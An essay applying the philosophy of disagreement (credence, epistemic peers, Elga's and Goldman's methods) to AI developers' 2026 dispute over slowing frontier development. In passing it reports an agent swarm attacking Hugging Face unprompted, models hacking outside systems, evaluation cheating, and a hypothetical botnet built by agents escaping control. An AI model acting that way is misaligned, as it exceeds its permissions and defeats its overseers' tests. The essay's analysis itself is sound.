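# Deferring to superiors and to peers when AI developers disagree

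## Peers, superiors and inferiors in a disagreement

The epistemology of disagreement is the branch of philosophy that studies how people should adjust their beliefs when they learn that someone disagrees with them. It belongs to social epistemology, the study of how we should rely on other people's judgment. Its standard examples are small, such as two friends who divide a restaurant bill and get different answers, but the same problem arises when companies disagree about dangers to the public. One AI company may judge a new model too dangerous to release while another, with much the same evidence, judges it safe. How far either should move towards the other's view depends on whether it considers the other a better, equal or worse judge of the matter.

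A frontier developer, or "developer" for short, is a company able to build AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the National Law Review's summary. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

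Most of the people hurt in such an incident would have had no say in the release. The developer's estimate of the risk matters to them because the developer acts on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the protocols companies use to decide whether, how and on what conditions to release a system. Some regulators also require companies to give their reasons for a release. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers and to governments and standards bodies. They expected the probability of a catastrophic outcome to stay above 10% for five of the survey's 24 risks, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective precautions.

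### Credence

Estimates of risk come in degrees, so the words "believe" and "disbelieve" are too coarse to describe them. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, it is acceptable for someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim to pay up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. This connection to betting gives the number a practical meaning, but it is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse the ticket and still be confident of rain.

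The betting rule also implies that a person can avoid a sure loss only if their credences in a claim and its denial sum to 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial. By the rule, they will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if it is false. They spend $105, but exactly one ticket will pay out, so they are certain to lose $5.

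A conditional credence is a person's confidence that one thing is true, supposing that another is true. For example, someone might be fairly sure that a match will go ahead but doubt that it will if it snows.

When beliefs are expressed as credences, any difference between two people's credences can count as a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) acknowledges that this is a slightly artificial use of the word. For catastrophic risks, it is more useful than the ordinary one. Suppose one developer has a credence of 0.99 that a model will cause no catastrophe and another has a credence of 0.90. Both will say they believe the model is safe, but the second thinks a catastrophe is ten times as likely as the first does.

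### Who is better placed to know

*Taking Issue* (Matheson and Rivers, 2016) reviews a textbook on disagreement by the philosopher Bryan Frances. Frances holds that we must ask which party is in the better position to answer correctly before we can say how to respond to a disagreement. The other party may be a superior, a peer or an inferior, or no ranking may be available. The everyday examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

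An epistemic inferior is someone you think is less likely than you to be right about a claim. A child who believes that Hell is a real place at the centre of the earth is an adult's inferior on that question. An epistemic superior is someone you think is more likely than you to be right. An amateur baseball fan who thinks Babe Ruth was the greatest player ever is disagreeing with a superior when he learns that someone who has written several books on baseball history thinks otherwise. An epistemic peer is someone you think is as likely as you to be right. Two sisters who remember different names for the town where the family once went on holiday are peers if each knows from long experience that the other's memory for such things is about as good as her own.

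In the unknown case, you have no basis for rating the other person as a peer, a superior or an inferior. For example, you and a neighbour might disagree about whether property taxes will rise next year. You may know that you are cleverer than she is, but not how closely she follows local politics or how long she has thought about the question.

Whether someone is your peer, superior or inferior depends on the claim in question. Elga (2006) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that someone may count a friend as a peer in arithmetic but as less than a peer on euthanasia. Likewise, a developer could be the better judge of whether a model can help with a cyberattack but the worse judge of whether it will deceive its users. A peer doesn't have to match you in everything that makes for good judgment, such as evidence, ability and time spent on the question, because strength in one respect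 can make up for weakness in another. Some philosophers define peers as equals in evidence and intellectual virtue, but defining them as equally likely to be right bears directly on how much to trust their opinions. By this definition, two people with poor judgment can be peers.

The ratings are also opinions, and they can be wrong. Elga starts from whom you *count* as a peer, not from who is one, because misleading evidence can make it reasonable to take a wise advisor for a fool. In Frances's examples in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors* (2012), you rate the other person before you learn what she thinks about the disputed claim, and you would have insisted then that she was at least as likely as you to get it right. Her dissent has force because of that earlier rating.

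The proper response to a superior or an inferior often looks easy to identify. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines a friend who gives moderate credence to the idea that Christensen had cereal for breakfast, when Christensen vividly remembers bacon and eggs. The friend lacks evidence, so Christensen has no reason to budge. Another friend is convinced her child is the best violinist in the school. She has heard the same playing as everyone else, but parents tend to misjudge such things, so again there is little reason to budge. Christensen holds that one should change one's mind when the other person has more evidence or handles it better. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, reports wide agreement that the inferior should move towards the superior's view. However, according to Matheson and Rivers, Frances's textbook begins with simple rules of this kind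 for peers and superiors, finds apparent counterexamples to each, revises the rules, finds more counterexamples, and ends without any universal principle.

Unknown cases are probably more common than any of these, and both Croce and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggest treating them like disagreements between peers. The Encyclopedia draws an analogy with weight. Two people almost never weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell which of them is heavier, you will make the same decisions as if their weights were equal. That seems right for a single decision, but new information should affect the two cases differently. Someone who has weighed both people and found them equal will not change her mind on seeing that one wears larger shoes, while someone who knew nothing about their weights might reasonably do so. A developer that has no basis for rating a rival should therefore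 be much more willing to revise its assumption that they are equal than one that has compared the two companies' past forecasts and found them equally accurate.

### Likelihood peers and conditional peers

"As likely as you to be right" has two readings, and the same person can count as your peer on one but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the two readings with two cases taken from Frances.

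In the first case, you believe that global warming is happening. You think Taylor is about as likely as you to judge the question correctly, because she knows the expert consensus about as well as you do and respects it as much. You have not yet heard her opinion. This makes her your *likelihood peer*. Someone then asks how likely it is that you would be right and Taylor wrong if she turned out to deny global warming. You answer 95%, which leaves 5% for the opposite result, so you think the error is 19 times as likely to be hers. Taylor is therefore far from being your *conditional peer*, someone you think is as likely as you to be right, supposing that the two of you disagree.

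It may seem inconsistent to call her an equal and also to give yourself odds of 19 to 1. The two fit together because you hardly expect the disagreement to happen. Say you give it a probability of 1%. Within that 1%, you are right 95% of the time and she is right 5% of the time, so your overall chance of being right exceeds hers by 0.95 minus 0.05, or 0.9, of a percentage point. In the other 99% you agree, and you are right or wrong together. A gap of less than one point is small enough to pass as "about equally likely". If you expected to disagree half the time, the same 95% would open a gap of 45 points, and you could not call her a peer in any sense. (On a yes-or-no question, exactly equal chances would force an even split of the disagreements. The Taylor case depends on the "about".)

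The second case concerns Janice and Danny, who took the same mathematics classes all through school and got almost the same marks. They often disagreed about the answers to homework problems. When they did, as far as they could establish, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. Knowing this, the next time they disagree and neither has any special advantage, Danny should think Janice's answer is as likely to be correct as his own. She is both his likelihood peer and his conditional peer.

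The ratings rest on different evidence. Danny has a record of the disagreements themselves, while you have only a general impression of Taylor and great confidence in the claim she might deny. The 95% comes almost entirely from that confidence. Philosophers disagree about whether you may use confidence in a disputed claim to lower your rating of the person who disputes it. Elga also defines a peer conditionally, as someone equally likely to be mistaken if a disagreement arises, but he asks you to set aside your own reasoning about the claim when you make the rating.

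Two developers could easily have the same relationship as you and Taylor. Each respects the other's engineers, and they agree about most models, so each sincerely calls the other an equal. But they cannot infer from any of this who is more likely to be right in the rare case where one thinks a model is dangerous and the other does not.

### The restaurant bill

Christensen gives the standard case for conciliation, which means moving your credence towards that of someone who disagrees with you. Five friends have finished dinner and can all see the total on the bill. They agree to add a 20% tip and split the whole evenly. Christensen and one of the friends each do the sum in their heads, and he becomes highly confident that each share is $43, while the friend becomes just as confident that it is $45.

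Christensen then rules out the ways one of them might have an edge. The two have a long history of dividing bills like this. They nearly always agree, and when they do not, she has been right as often as he has. Neither is especially tired or alert tonight, and neither has had much more wine or coffee than the other. Both felt as sure of this calculation as they usually do. Christensen thinks it is clear that he should become less confident in $43 and more confident in $45. He also thinks, though he grants this is less obvious, that he should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

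The compromise is between degrees of confidence, not sums of money. Neither calculation supports a share of $44, and nothing else in the story makes it likely. The verdict also allows for the possibility that both friends miscalculated.

Many philosophers find the verdict hard to resist, and it is the main support for the equal weight view, which holds that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as your own. But the case is set up so that the friend's record in past disagreements makes her a conditional peer, and a sum has a definite answer that anyone can check with a calculator. Christensen offers a second case that is closer to an estimate of risk. Two meteorologists trained at the same school study the same data and apply the same models, which call for some judgment about how similar one weather pattern is to another. One arrives at a credence of 0.55 in rain tomorrow and the other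 at 0.45. Their past forecasts have scored equally well. Christensen again says that each should move toward the other's credence. Developers who estimate the risk from a new model resemble the meteorologists more than the diners, but they don't get the daily feedback that meteorologists get on their forecasts.

### Elga's two questions

Elga divides the problem of how to use an advisor's opinion into two questions. The first is how far to defer to her judgment, which might be worthless, about as good as your own, or better but still imperfect. The second is how to take her opinion into account once you have rated her judgment.

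Nearly all of Elga's paper concerns the second question. In its answer, your rating of the other person is the conditional probability that you would be right if the two of you disagreed in circumstances like these. When you do disagree, that probability becomes your confidence that you are right. It is 50% with a peer, lower with a superior and higher with an inferior.

A developer's estimate of how likely it is to be right in a disagreement can determine its conclusion, so the estimate needs to be accurate. Suppose a developer concludes that its new model is safe to release, and a rival concludes that it is not. If the developer rated its own chance of being right in such a dispute at 80%, it should now be 80% confident that the model is safe. If it rated its chance at 20%, it should be 80% confident that the model is unsafe. The evidence about the model and the rival's opinion are the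 same in both cases, and only the developer's rating of itself differs.

Elga sets aside the question of where the rating should come from, offering "no substantive answer". The reason given is that the question is huge, difficult and different in every domain, since judging a dentist has little in common with judging a weather forecaster or a gossipy neighbour. Elga likens it to asking when a body of evidence supports a hypothesis.

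For AI developers this is the harder of the two questions. Friends who split bills can check who was right in the past, but a developer has no such record for catastrophes that have not happened. Its opinion of a rival's judgment is likely to depend on its views about which safety tests are meaningful and how well today's models predict future ones. Those views are often part of what the two companies disagree about. Elga recognises the same difficulty in political and moral disputes, where people can rarely rate one another's judgment on grounds independent of the issue.

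## Finding the factual claim that AI developers dispute

Elga's method requires a claim that one party accepts and the other rejects, so that each can ask which of them is more likely to be right about it. AI companies rarely present their disagreements this way. Their public statements mix evidence about today's models with guesses about later ones, opinions of their rivals and views about which risks are worth taking. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies publicly disagreed over whether to slow AI development together. Deference could settle only some parts of that dispute.

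### The split of September 2026

The dispute followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic. Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked.

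Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei added that limiting the speed of progress did not mean halting the training of models.

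Sam Altman of OpenAI called the evaluators a "great idea" and promised to do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected other reactions. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety measures are worth their significant drawbacks. Elon Musk of xAI, who had earlier suggested that rivals test each other's models, reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished.

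Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He wrote on X that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to move at a safe pace by itself, as ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this" first. In an interview quoted in Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026), he said that a lab that finds problems should take whatever time it needs internally.

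Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, took the most dismissive view. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and is not a frontier developer. In remarks quoted by Huamani, he said that market forces already do the job and no new laws are necessary. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that he wants AI developed "as fast as we can".

Two weeks later, on 29 September, both camps signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories of the one-page pact were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as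 the companies accepting responsibility for safety. At the signing, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

In November, Amodei moved from voluntary steps to legislation, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines in five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considered a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. All six companies have accepted outside evaluators in principle, so the open dispute in December 2026 is mostly about how fast development should go and whether governments should limit its speed by law.

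### Facts, forecasts, values and interests

**Claims about current models** are the easiest to leave to someone better placed to judge. Amodei says that incidents similar to the one at Hugging Face but less severe have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The company that ran the agents has records of what they did, so a rival without those records should give its account considerable weight. Huang's position also depends on a claim about current models. In remarks reported in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026), he said that labs that cannot control their systems should shut down. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two men roughly agree on what should follow if control is impossible, but they disagree about how hard control is, and experiments can provide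 evidence about that.

**Forecasts about later models** allow deference in principle, because some people forecast better than others. Amodei worries about what a more capable swarm could do within 6 to 12 months, and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Zuckerberg expects "a very positive future for everyone". Huang told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He also considers predictions of human extinction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*). If he means that nobody can forecast extinction, his own forecast of zero has no better basis than a rival's 10%. He may instead mean that the evidence points against extinction, but then he is claiming to read it better than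 Amodei does, and one can ask whether he does.

Amodei and Zuckerberg disagree more about **how rivals and governments will behave** than about the technology. Zuckerberg urged companies to spend most of their computing power on serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". But he expects ordinary incentives to restrain them, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask and labs face significant liability for harm, he argues in the post quoted by Barmann (2026) in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*. Amodei thinks that commercial competition can make the risks worse, and he has little faith that governments will act quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

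Even here they differ only in degree. Amodei's November essay describes market-like pressures that favour safety. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. The dispute is therefore about which pressure is stronger, and skill at building models gives neither man much authority on that. An economist or a historian of regulation might be the superior of both. Meta's own record is relevant but ambiguous. Reuters reported that in August Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had misled consumers about harm to children. Companies have reason to fear a penalty that large, but it came years after the conduct the states complained of.

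**Value judgments** remain even if everyone agrees on the probabilities. Amodei illustrates the harm of delay by mentioning that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. More data about models will not settle how many months of delayed medicine are worth a given reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Satya Nadella of Microsoft raised a different question of values when he welcomed "deliberate pacing" but objected to a handful of companies controlling it. His objection would stand even if those companies were the best judges of the risk, since people who bear a risk may be entitled to a say in it without being experts.

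**Commercial interests** are not claims, so a listener can't defer to them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Barmann sees Zuckerberg as trying to keep Meta free to catch up. Nvidia earns more when companies build faster. These interests are a reason to check each man's claims more carefully, but they don't make any of the claims false.

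### Disagreeing about a belief and about an action

Philosophers distinguish disagreement over what is true from disagreement over what to do, and either can occur without the other. Suppose two developers both put the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe at 2%. One will accept a risk of at most 1% and the other will accept up to 5%, so they disagree about launching the model even though they agree about the facts. Neither can resolve this by deferring to the other's estimate, because the estimates are the same. Now suppose that their estimates are 0.1% and 0.8% and that both would accept 1%. Both would launch the model, even though their estimates differ by a factor of eight.

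One can restate a dispute about what to do as a dispute about a claim, such as "we ought to launch". That claim combines an estimate of the risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable. A developer that defers to a rival on the whole claim accepts the rival's values as well as its expertise, perhaps without noticing.

Actions also leave less room for indecision than claims do. A developer can suspend judgment on a claim instead of accepting or rejecting it, but suspending judgment on a launch planned for Friday amounts to not launching. A limited release to a few customers may be a sensible compromise, but the developer must decide on that too.

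The default is the opposite for a coordinated slowdown, because a company that cannot decide whether to join one continues at its present speed. Uncertainty about the same risk can therefore delay the release of a finished model while training of the next one continues. Companies that stay undecided do in practice what Zuckerberg and Huang recommend, whether or not the evidence supports it.

### Whether public statements reveal credences

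All of this assumes that the speakers believe what they say, and perhaps they do not. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) cites experts and former government evaluators who thought that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. A statement made for such a purpose is poor evidence of the speaker's credence, and a rival that moved towards it would be responding to marketing.

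Several facts support the suspicion. Each leader's public position suits his company. Basu mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, which is hard to reconcile with great concern at the time. Huang's apparent change of tone is weaker evidence. In August he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, and in September he said the risk was zero, but he could have given the August advice while being sure that things were under control.

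However, some of the statements are older than the interests that supposedly explain them. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and Musk voiced similar concerns well before this dispute. This is evidence that neither man invented his worries for the occasion, although either could sincerely hold an old belief and still choose when to publicise it.

A company's actions are often better evidence of its beliefs than its statements, provided that a company with different beliefs would have acted differently. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that a company is seriously worried, and that a worried company would sign the White House accord with probability 0.95 and an unworried one with probability 0.90. A signature should raise the observer's confidence that the company is worried only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If the company instead takes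 a step that requires a real sacrifice, which a worried company would take with probability 0.60 and an unworried one with probability 0.15, the observer's confidence should rise to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. These numbers are invented, but signatures from companies as far apart as Anthropic and Nvidia suggest that signing required little sacrifice.

The costlier acts are open to more than one reading:

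- Anthropic committed itself to letting outsiders in before any rival did, and those outsiders may report things that embarrass it. But by Amodei's own account a reputation for responsibility also attracts recruits.
- Altman said OpenAI would delay its public share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.
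- Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list remote dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is compatible with a low credence.
- Meta's delay of Muse cost it months in a race where it was behind. It supports Zuckerberg's claim that a lab can slow down alone, though only Meta knows how much of the delay was for safety.

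My reading of this record would be hard to defend if it treated any of these men as simply lying or simply candid.

Commercial interest can also distort an honest belief, and a listener should treat that differently from a lie. A sincere but biased estimate is still an opinion the listener can defer to, though the bias makes the speaker less reliable. If the speaker doesn't believe his own estimate, the listener can rely only on the evidence he has offered, such as the Hugging Face attack, which others can examine without trusting him.

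### From a slogan to a claim with a date and a probability

In *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Martindale (2026) reports an Anthropic whistleblower's warning that AI could "kill us all" by 2030, and Huang's reply that such worries are "made up". Nobody can use this exchange to decide whom to believe, because "could" is true at any probability above zero and "made up" describes the worriers without giving a probability. Betting doesn't help either, because the winner of a bet that everyone dies couldn't collect.

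Amodei's September 2026 essay has a better starting point. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers that defenders cannot easily win back. He suggests the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast covers March to September 2027, so as of December 2026 that period has not yet begun.

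His sentence still needs work. It concerns what a swarm could do, and a swarm might be able to build such a botnet without ever doing so. It gives no probability. It also depends on what companies do in the meantime: Amodei himself rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of "cosmic dice" with fixed odds. A version that two developers could both put a number on might read:

> If developers keep improving and safeguarding their models as they did in September 2026, then by 30 September 2027 AI agents will have built a botnet that causes at least $100 billion in damage, without anyone instructing them to build it.

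If the companies slow down, the claim's condition isn't met, and no forecast counts as right or wrong. Otherwise, the claim will turn out true or false on a known date. Breaking the claim into steps shows where two developers disagree. The credences below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents are capable of it by the date | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| If capable, some escape control and attempt it | 0.20 | 0.02 |
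| If they attempt it, damage reaches $100 billion | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| All three (the product) | 0.03 | 0.003 |

A thinks the event is ten times as likely as B does, and the whole difference comes from the second step. They need to find out which of them knows more about how often agents escape control, and they can start now by comparing incidents and test results. They don't need to argue about the future of humanity, or even about how capable agents will become. Huang could assign zero probability to the end of the world and still agree with A on this claim, since a ruinous botnet would leave almost everyone alive.

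## Judging which developer is better placed to know

Once two developers have narrowed their dispute to a single claim, such as how often AI agents will escape control, each must rate the other as a judge of that claim. Elga's method starts from this rating and does not explain how to produce it. One way to begin is to ask what makes anyone likely to answer a question correctly. The rating should reflect the net effect of eight factors, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frances: cognitive ability, the evidence a person brings to bear, relevant background knowledge, time spent on the question, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues.

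### What the factors mean for a company

The factors describe individual people, but a company contains thousands of people who may disagree. The judgment that matters to the public is the one that decides a release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute produces with a panel of outside experts, recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also notes that it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. A rival that admires the safety researchers at either company may therefore be rating people who don't have the final say over releases.

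For a company, cognitive ability is the skill of the people who design its safety tests and interpret the results. Hundreds of excellent engineers add little if none of them works on the disputed question. The Future of Life Institute, for example, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Background knowledge is what the staff know about subjects other than the model. They need experience in computer security to estimate the damage from a botnet, and experience in a biology laboratory to estimate whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

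Evidence is usually the most unequal factor. A developer has the logs of its agents' work, the results of failed experiments and early versions of models that it never released. Its rivals have the public model and whatever the developer chose to publish. Attentiveness matters too, because logs are useful as evidence only if someone reads them. A developer that reads one log in a thousand has much less evidence than its logs could provide. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes.

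How much time and attention a safety team can give a model depends mostly on the company's schedule. A team that gets three weeks between the end of training and the launch can learn less than one that gets three months, and its members may spend part of those weeks on a lawsuit or a share sale. Money and reputation can both bias a company's judgment. Promising investors rapid progress gives a company some reason to overlook danger, while a company known for its warnings has some reason to keep finding it.

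A company's intellectual virtues, such as honesty and openness to bad news, depend on its rules as well as its people's character. An honest engineer who finds a problem doesn't help the company if she is afraid to report it. The Future of Life Institute said that Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

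Few developers will be equal on every factor. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, illustrates how hard it is to equalise the evidence alone by imagining two scrupulous philosophers who read the same books and journals, attend the same conferences and match their logged hours of study. Hardly anyone does this, so if peers must have the same evidence, people rarely have reason to call an opponent a peer. Developers could not do it, because each keeps most of its evidence secret. Unequal evidence is less of an obstacle if peers need only be equally likely to be right. King also argues that a disagreement can threaten a belief even when the opponents are not known to be equals, because it is often unclear who is better placed.

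### A separate rating for each question

A developer may be better placed than a rival to answer one question and worse placed to answer another, so an overall rating of the rival is of little use. A developer about to release a model is probably the superior of every rival on how that model behaves, because it has watched the model through months of training and internal use. It may be only a peer on how hard it will be to align much more capable models, because nobody has observed such models and its rivals extrapolate from much the same research. It is the inferior on whether a rival will cut short its own testing next spring, because the rival's managers set the schedule.

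A developer knows best how its model behaves for its own staff, but perhaps not how it behaves for strangers who attack it. Gray Swan, the security company behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, runs public contests in which people try to make AI models misbehave. Since September 2024 it has collected 8.5 million conversations with 147 models, so it can compare attacks on many developers' products. For the botnet claim, a developer might keep its own estimate of how often its agents escape control and adopt a security company's estimate of how much damage a botnet would do.

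The rival's managers know their own testing schedule but may not be truthful about it, so the developer can rate them as superiors on that question and still doubt their announcement.

### Why a lead in capability is weak evidence of good judgment

The company with the best models has one advantage in judging AI's dangers, because it sees new behaviour first. When Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026, at a cost as low as $50 per run, Anthropic had direct evidence about hacking ability at that level before its rivals could examine the model. Having the best models doesn't necessarily mean that a company understands AI or its dangers best.

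A developer's lead over its competitors comes mostly from chips, money, data and engineering, and none of these makes it good at estimating how often things go wrong. A carmaker can build the fastest car on the market and know less than an insurer about how often that car's drivers crash. A model's capability also doesn't reliably predict how it behaves. AISI found no clear trend in how often more capable models tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. It concluded that training techniques, including alignment training, have a large effect on cheating.

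A company's lead can count against its judgment as well as for it, because there may be a selection effect. Suppose several companies have equally good engineers and honestly disagree about the risk. The companies with the lowest estimates will spend the least time on precautions, so they will tend to get ahead. The leader is then more likely than the others to have underestimated the risk. I don't put much weight on this argument by itself, since Amodei called for slower development while Anthropic was ahead.

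The companies with the strongest models also get the best safety grades, though the pattern weakens further down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the top three places in the Future of Life Institute's index. Lower down, the American company xAI scored 0.65 on the index's grade-point scale, below the Chinese companies Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, was interviewed in Krishan (2026), *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*. He called it an interesting question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest companies and have been at this the longest, and declined to speculate. The explanation matters for deference because long experience would be a reason to trust a company's estimates, whereas wealth might only show that it can afford more safety staff.

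### Arguments and agreement

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert. Developers are experts themselves, and Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher a method that experts use to judge each other. In direct calibration, a scientist uses her own opinions on a subject to judge how much authority a colleague deserves. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of colleagues she has already judged directly. Neither works well for the disputed claim itself, because each developer would judge the other less reliable merely for disagreeing, which is forbidden by a rule many philosophers accept, called Independence. A developer therefore has to judge partly as a novice would. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for novices: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals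 by third parties, interests and biases, and track records.

A developer's engineers can study a rival's arguments in its safety reports and public essays, and they will understand technical language that a novice might not. But they cannot check a statement such as "our monitor caught 95% of the attempts" without the rival's logs. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if the listener cannot find out whether it is true, and much of a safety report is esoteric even to a competitor.

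The engineers can still learn something from how well the arguments hold up in debate. If one expert answers every objection and her opponent repeatedly can't, she probably knows more, even if a listener can't verify her answers. Goldman warns that quick and polished replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Chief executives have a lot of practice at giving such replies, so a written exchange between the two companies' engineers would be better evidence than a pair of interviews.

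A developer can also count how many other experts side with its rival, but the count misleads if those experts copied their opinions. Goldman demonstrates this with probabilities. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. The weight of their combined testimony is

> [P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if H is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if H is false)]

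Suppose X would believe H with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that X believes H then multiplies the odds of H by 4, so a listener who began at 50% should move to 80%. If Y blindly follows X, Y always agrees whether or not H is true, so Y's agreement leaves the odds unchanged and the listener should stay at 80%. The same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided that Y is no more likely to do so when X is right. Now suppose Y does some checking, and agrees with probability 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. Together, the two opinions multiply the original odds by 6, and the listener should move to about 86%. If Y had reached the conclusion independently and were as reliable as X, the two opinions would multiply the odds by 16, and the listener should move to 94%.

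AI developers are unlikely to be that independent. Huamani notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021, and that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Researchers at these companies read the same papers and use many of the same tests. Goldman points out that two experts in a field often share an influence even when neither influences the other. When Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all supported a slower pace in September 2026, a listener had good reason to count their views as fewer than four separate opinions. Dissenters can also copy one another, so a developer should also ask how independent the people who agree with Zuckerberg are.

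### Interests and track records

Interests are often the easiest thing to learn about an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Biased judgment may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. But a reader with no other evidence still has a reason to trust the nonprofit studies more.

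Evidence about interests is of limited use in choosing between AI developers. Nearly all of them profit from releasing models, so this shared interest gives little reason to prefer one developer's reassurance to another's. Goldman considers such field-wide bias harder for outsiders to detect than an individual's, and adds that a research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, which could also apply to safety researchers. Knowing someone's interest also shows only which way their opinion may be wrong, not by how much.

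Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Even novices can use them, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert can assess today. Only an astronomer can work out now whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have knowledge that others lack, especially if each question had too many possible answers for guessing to work.

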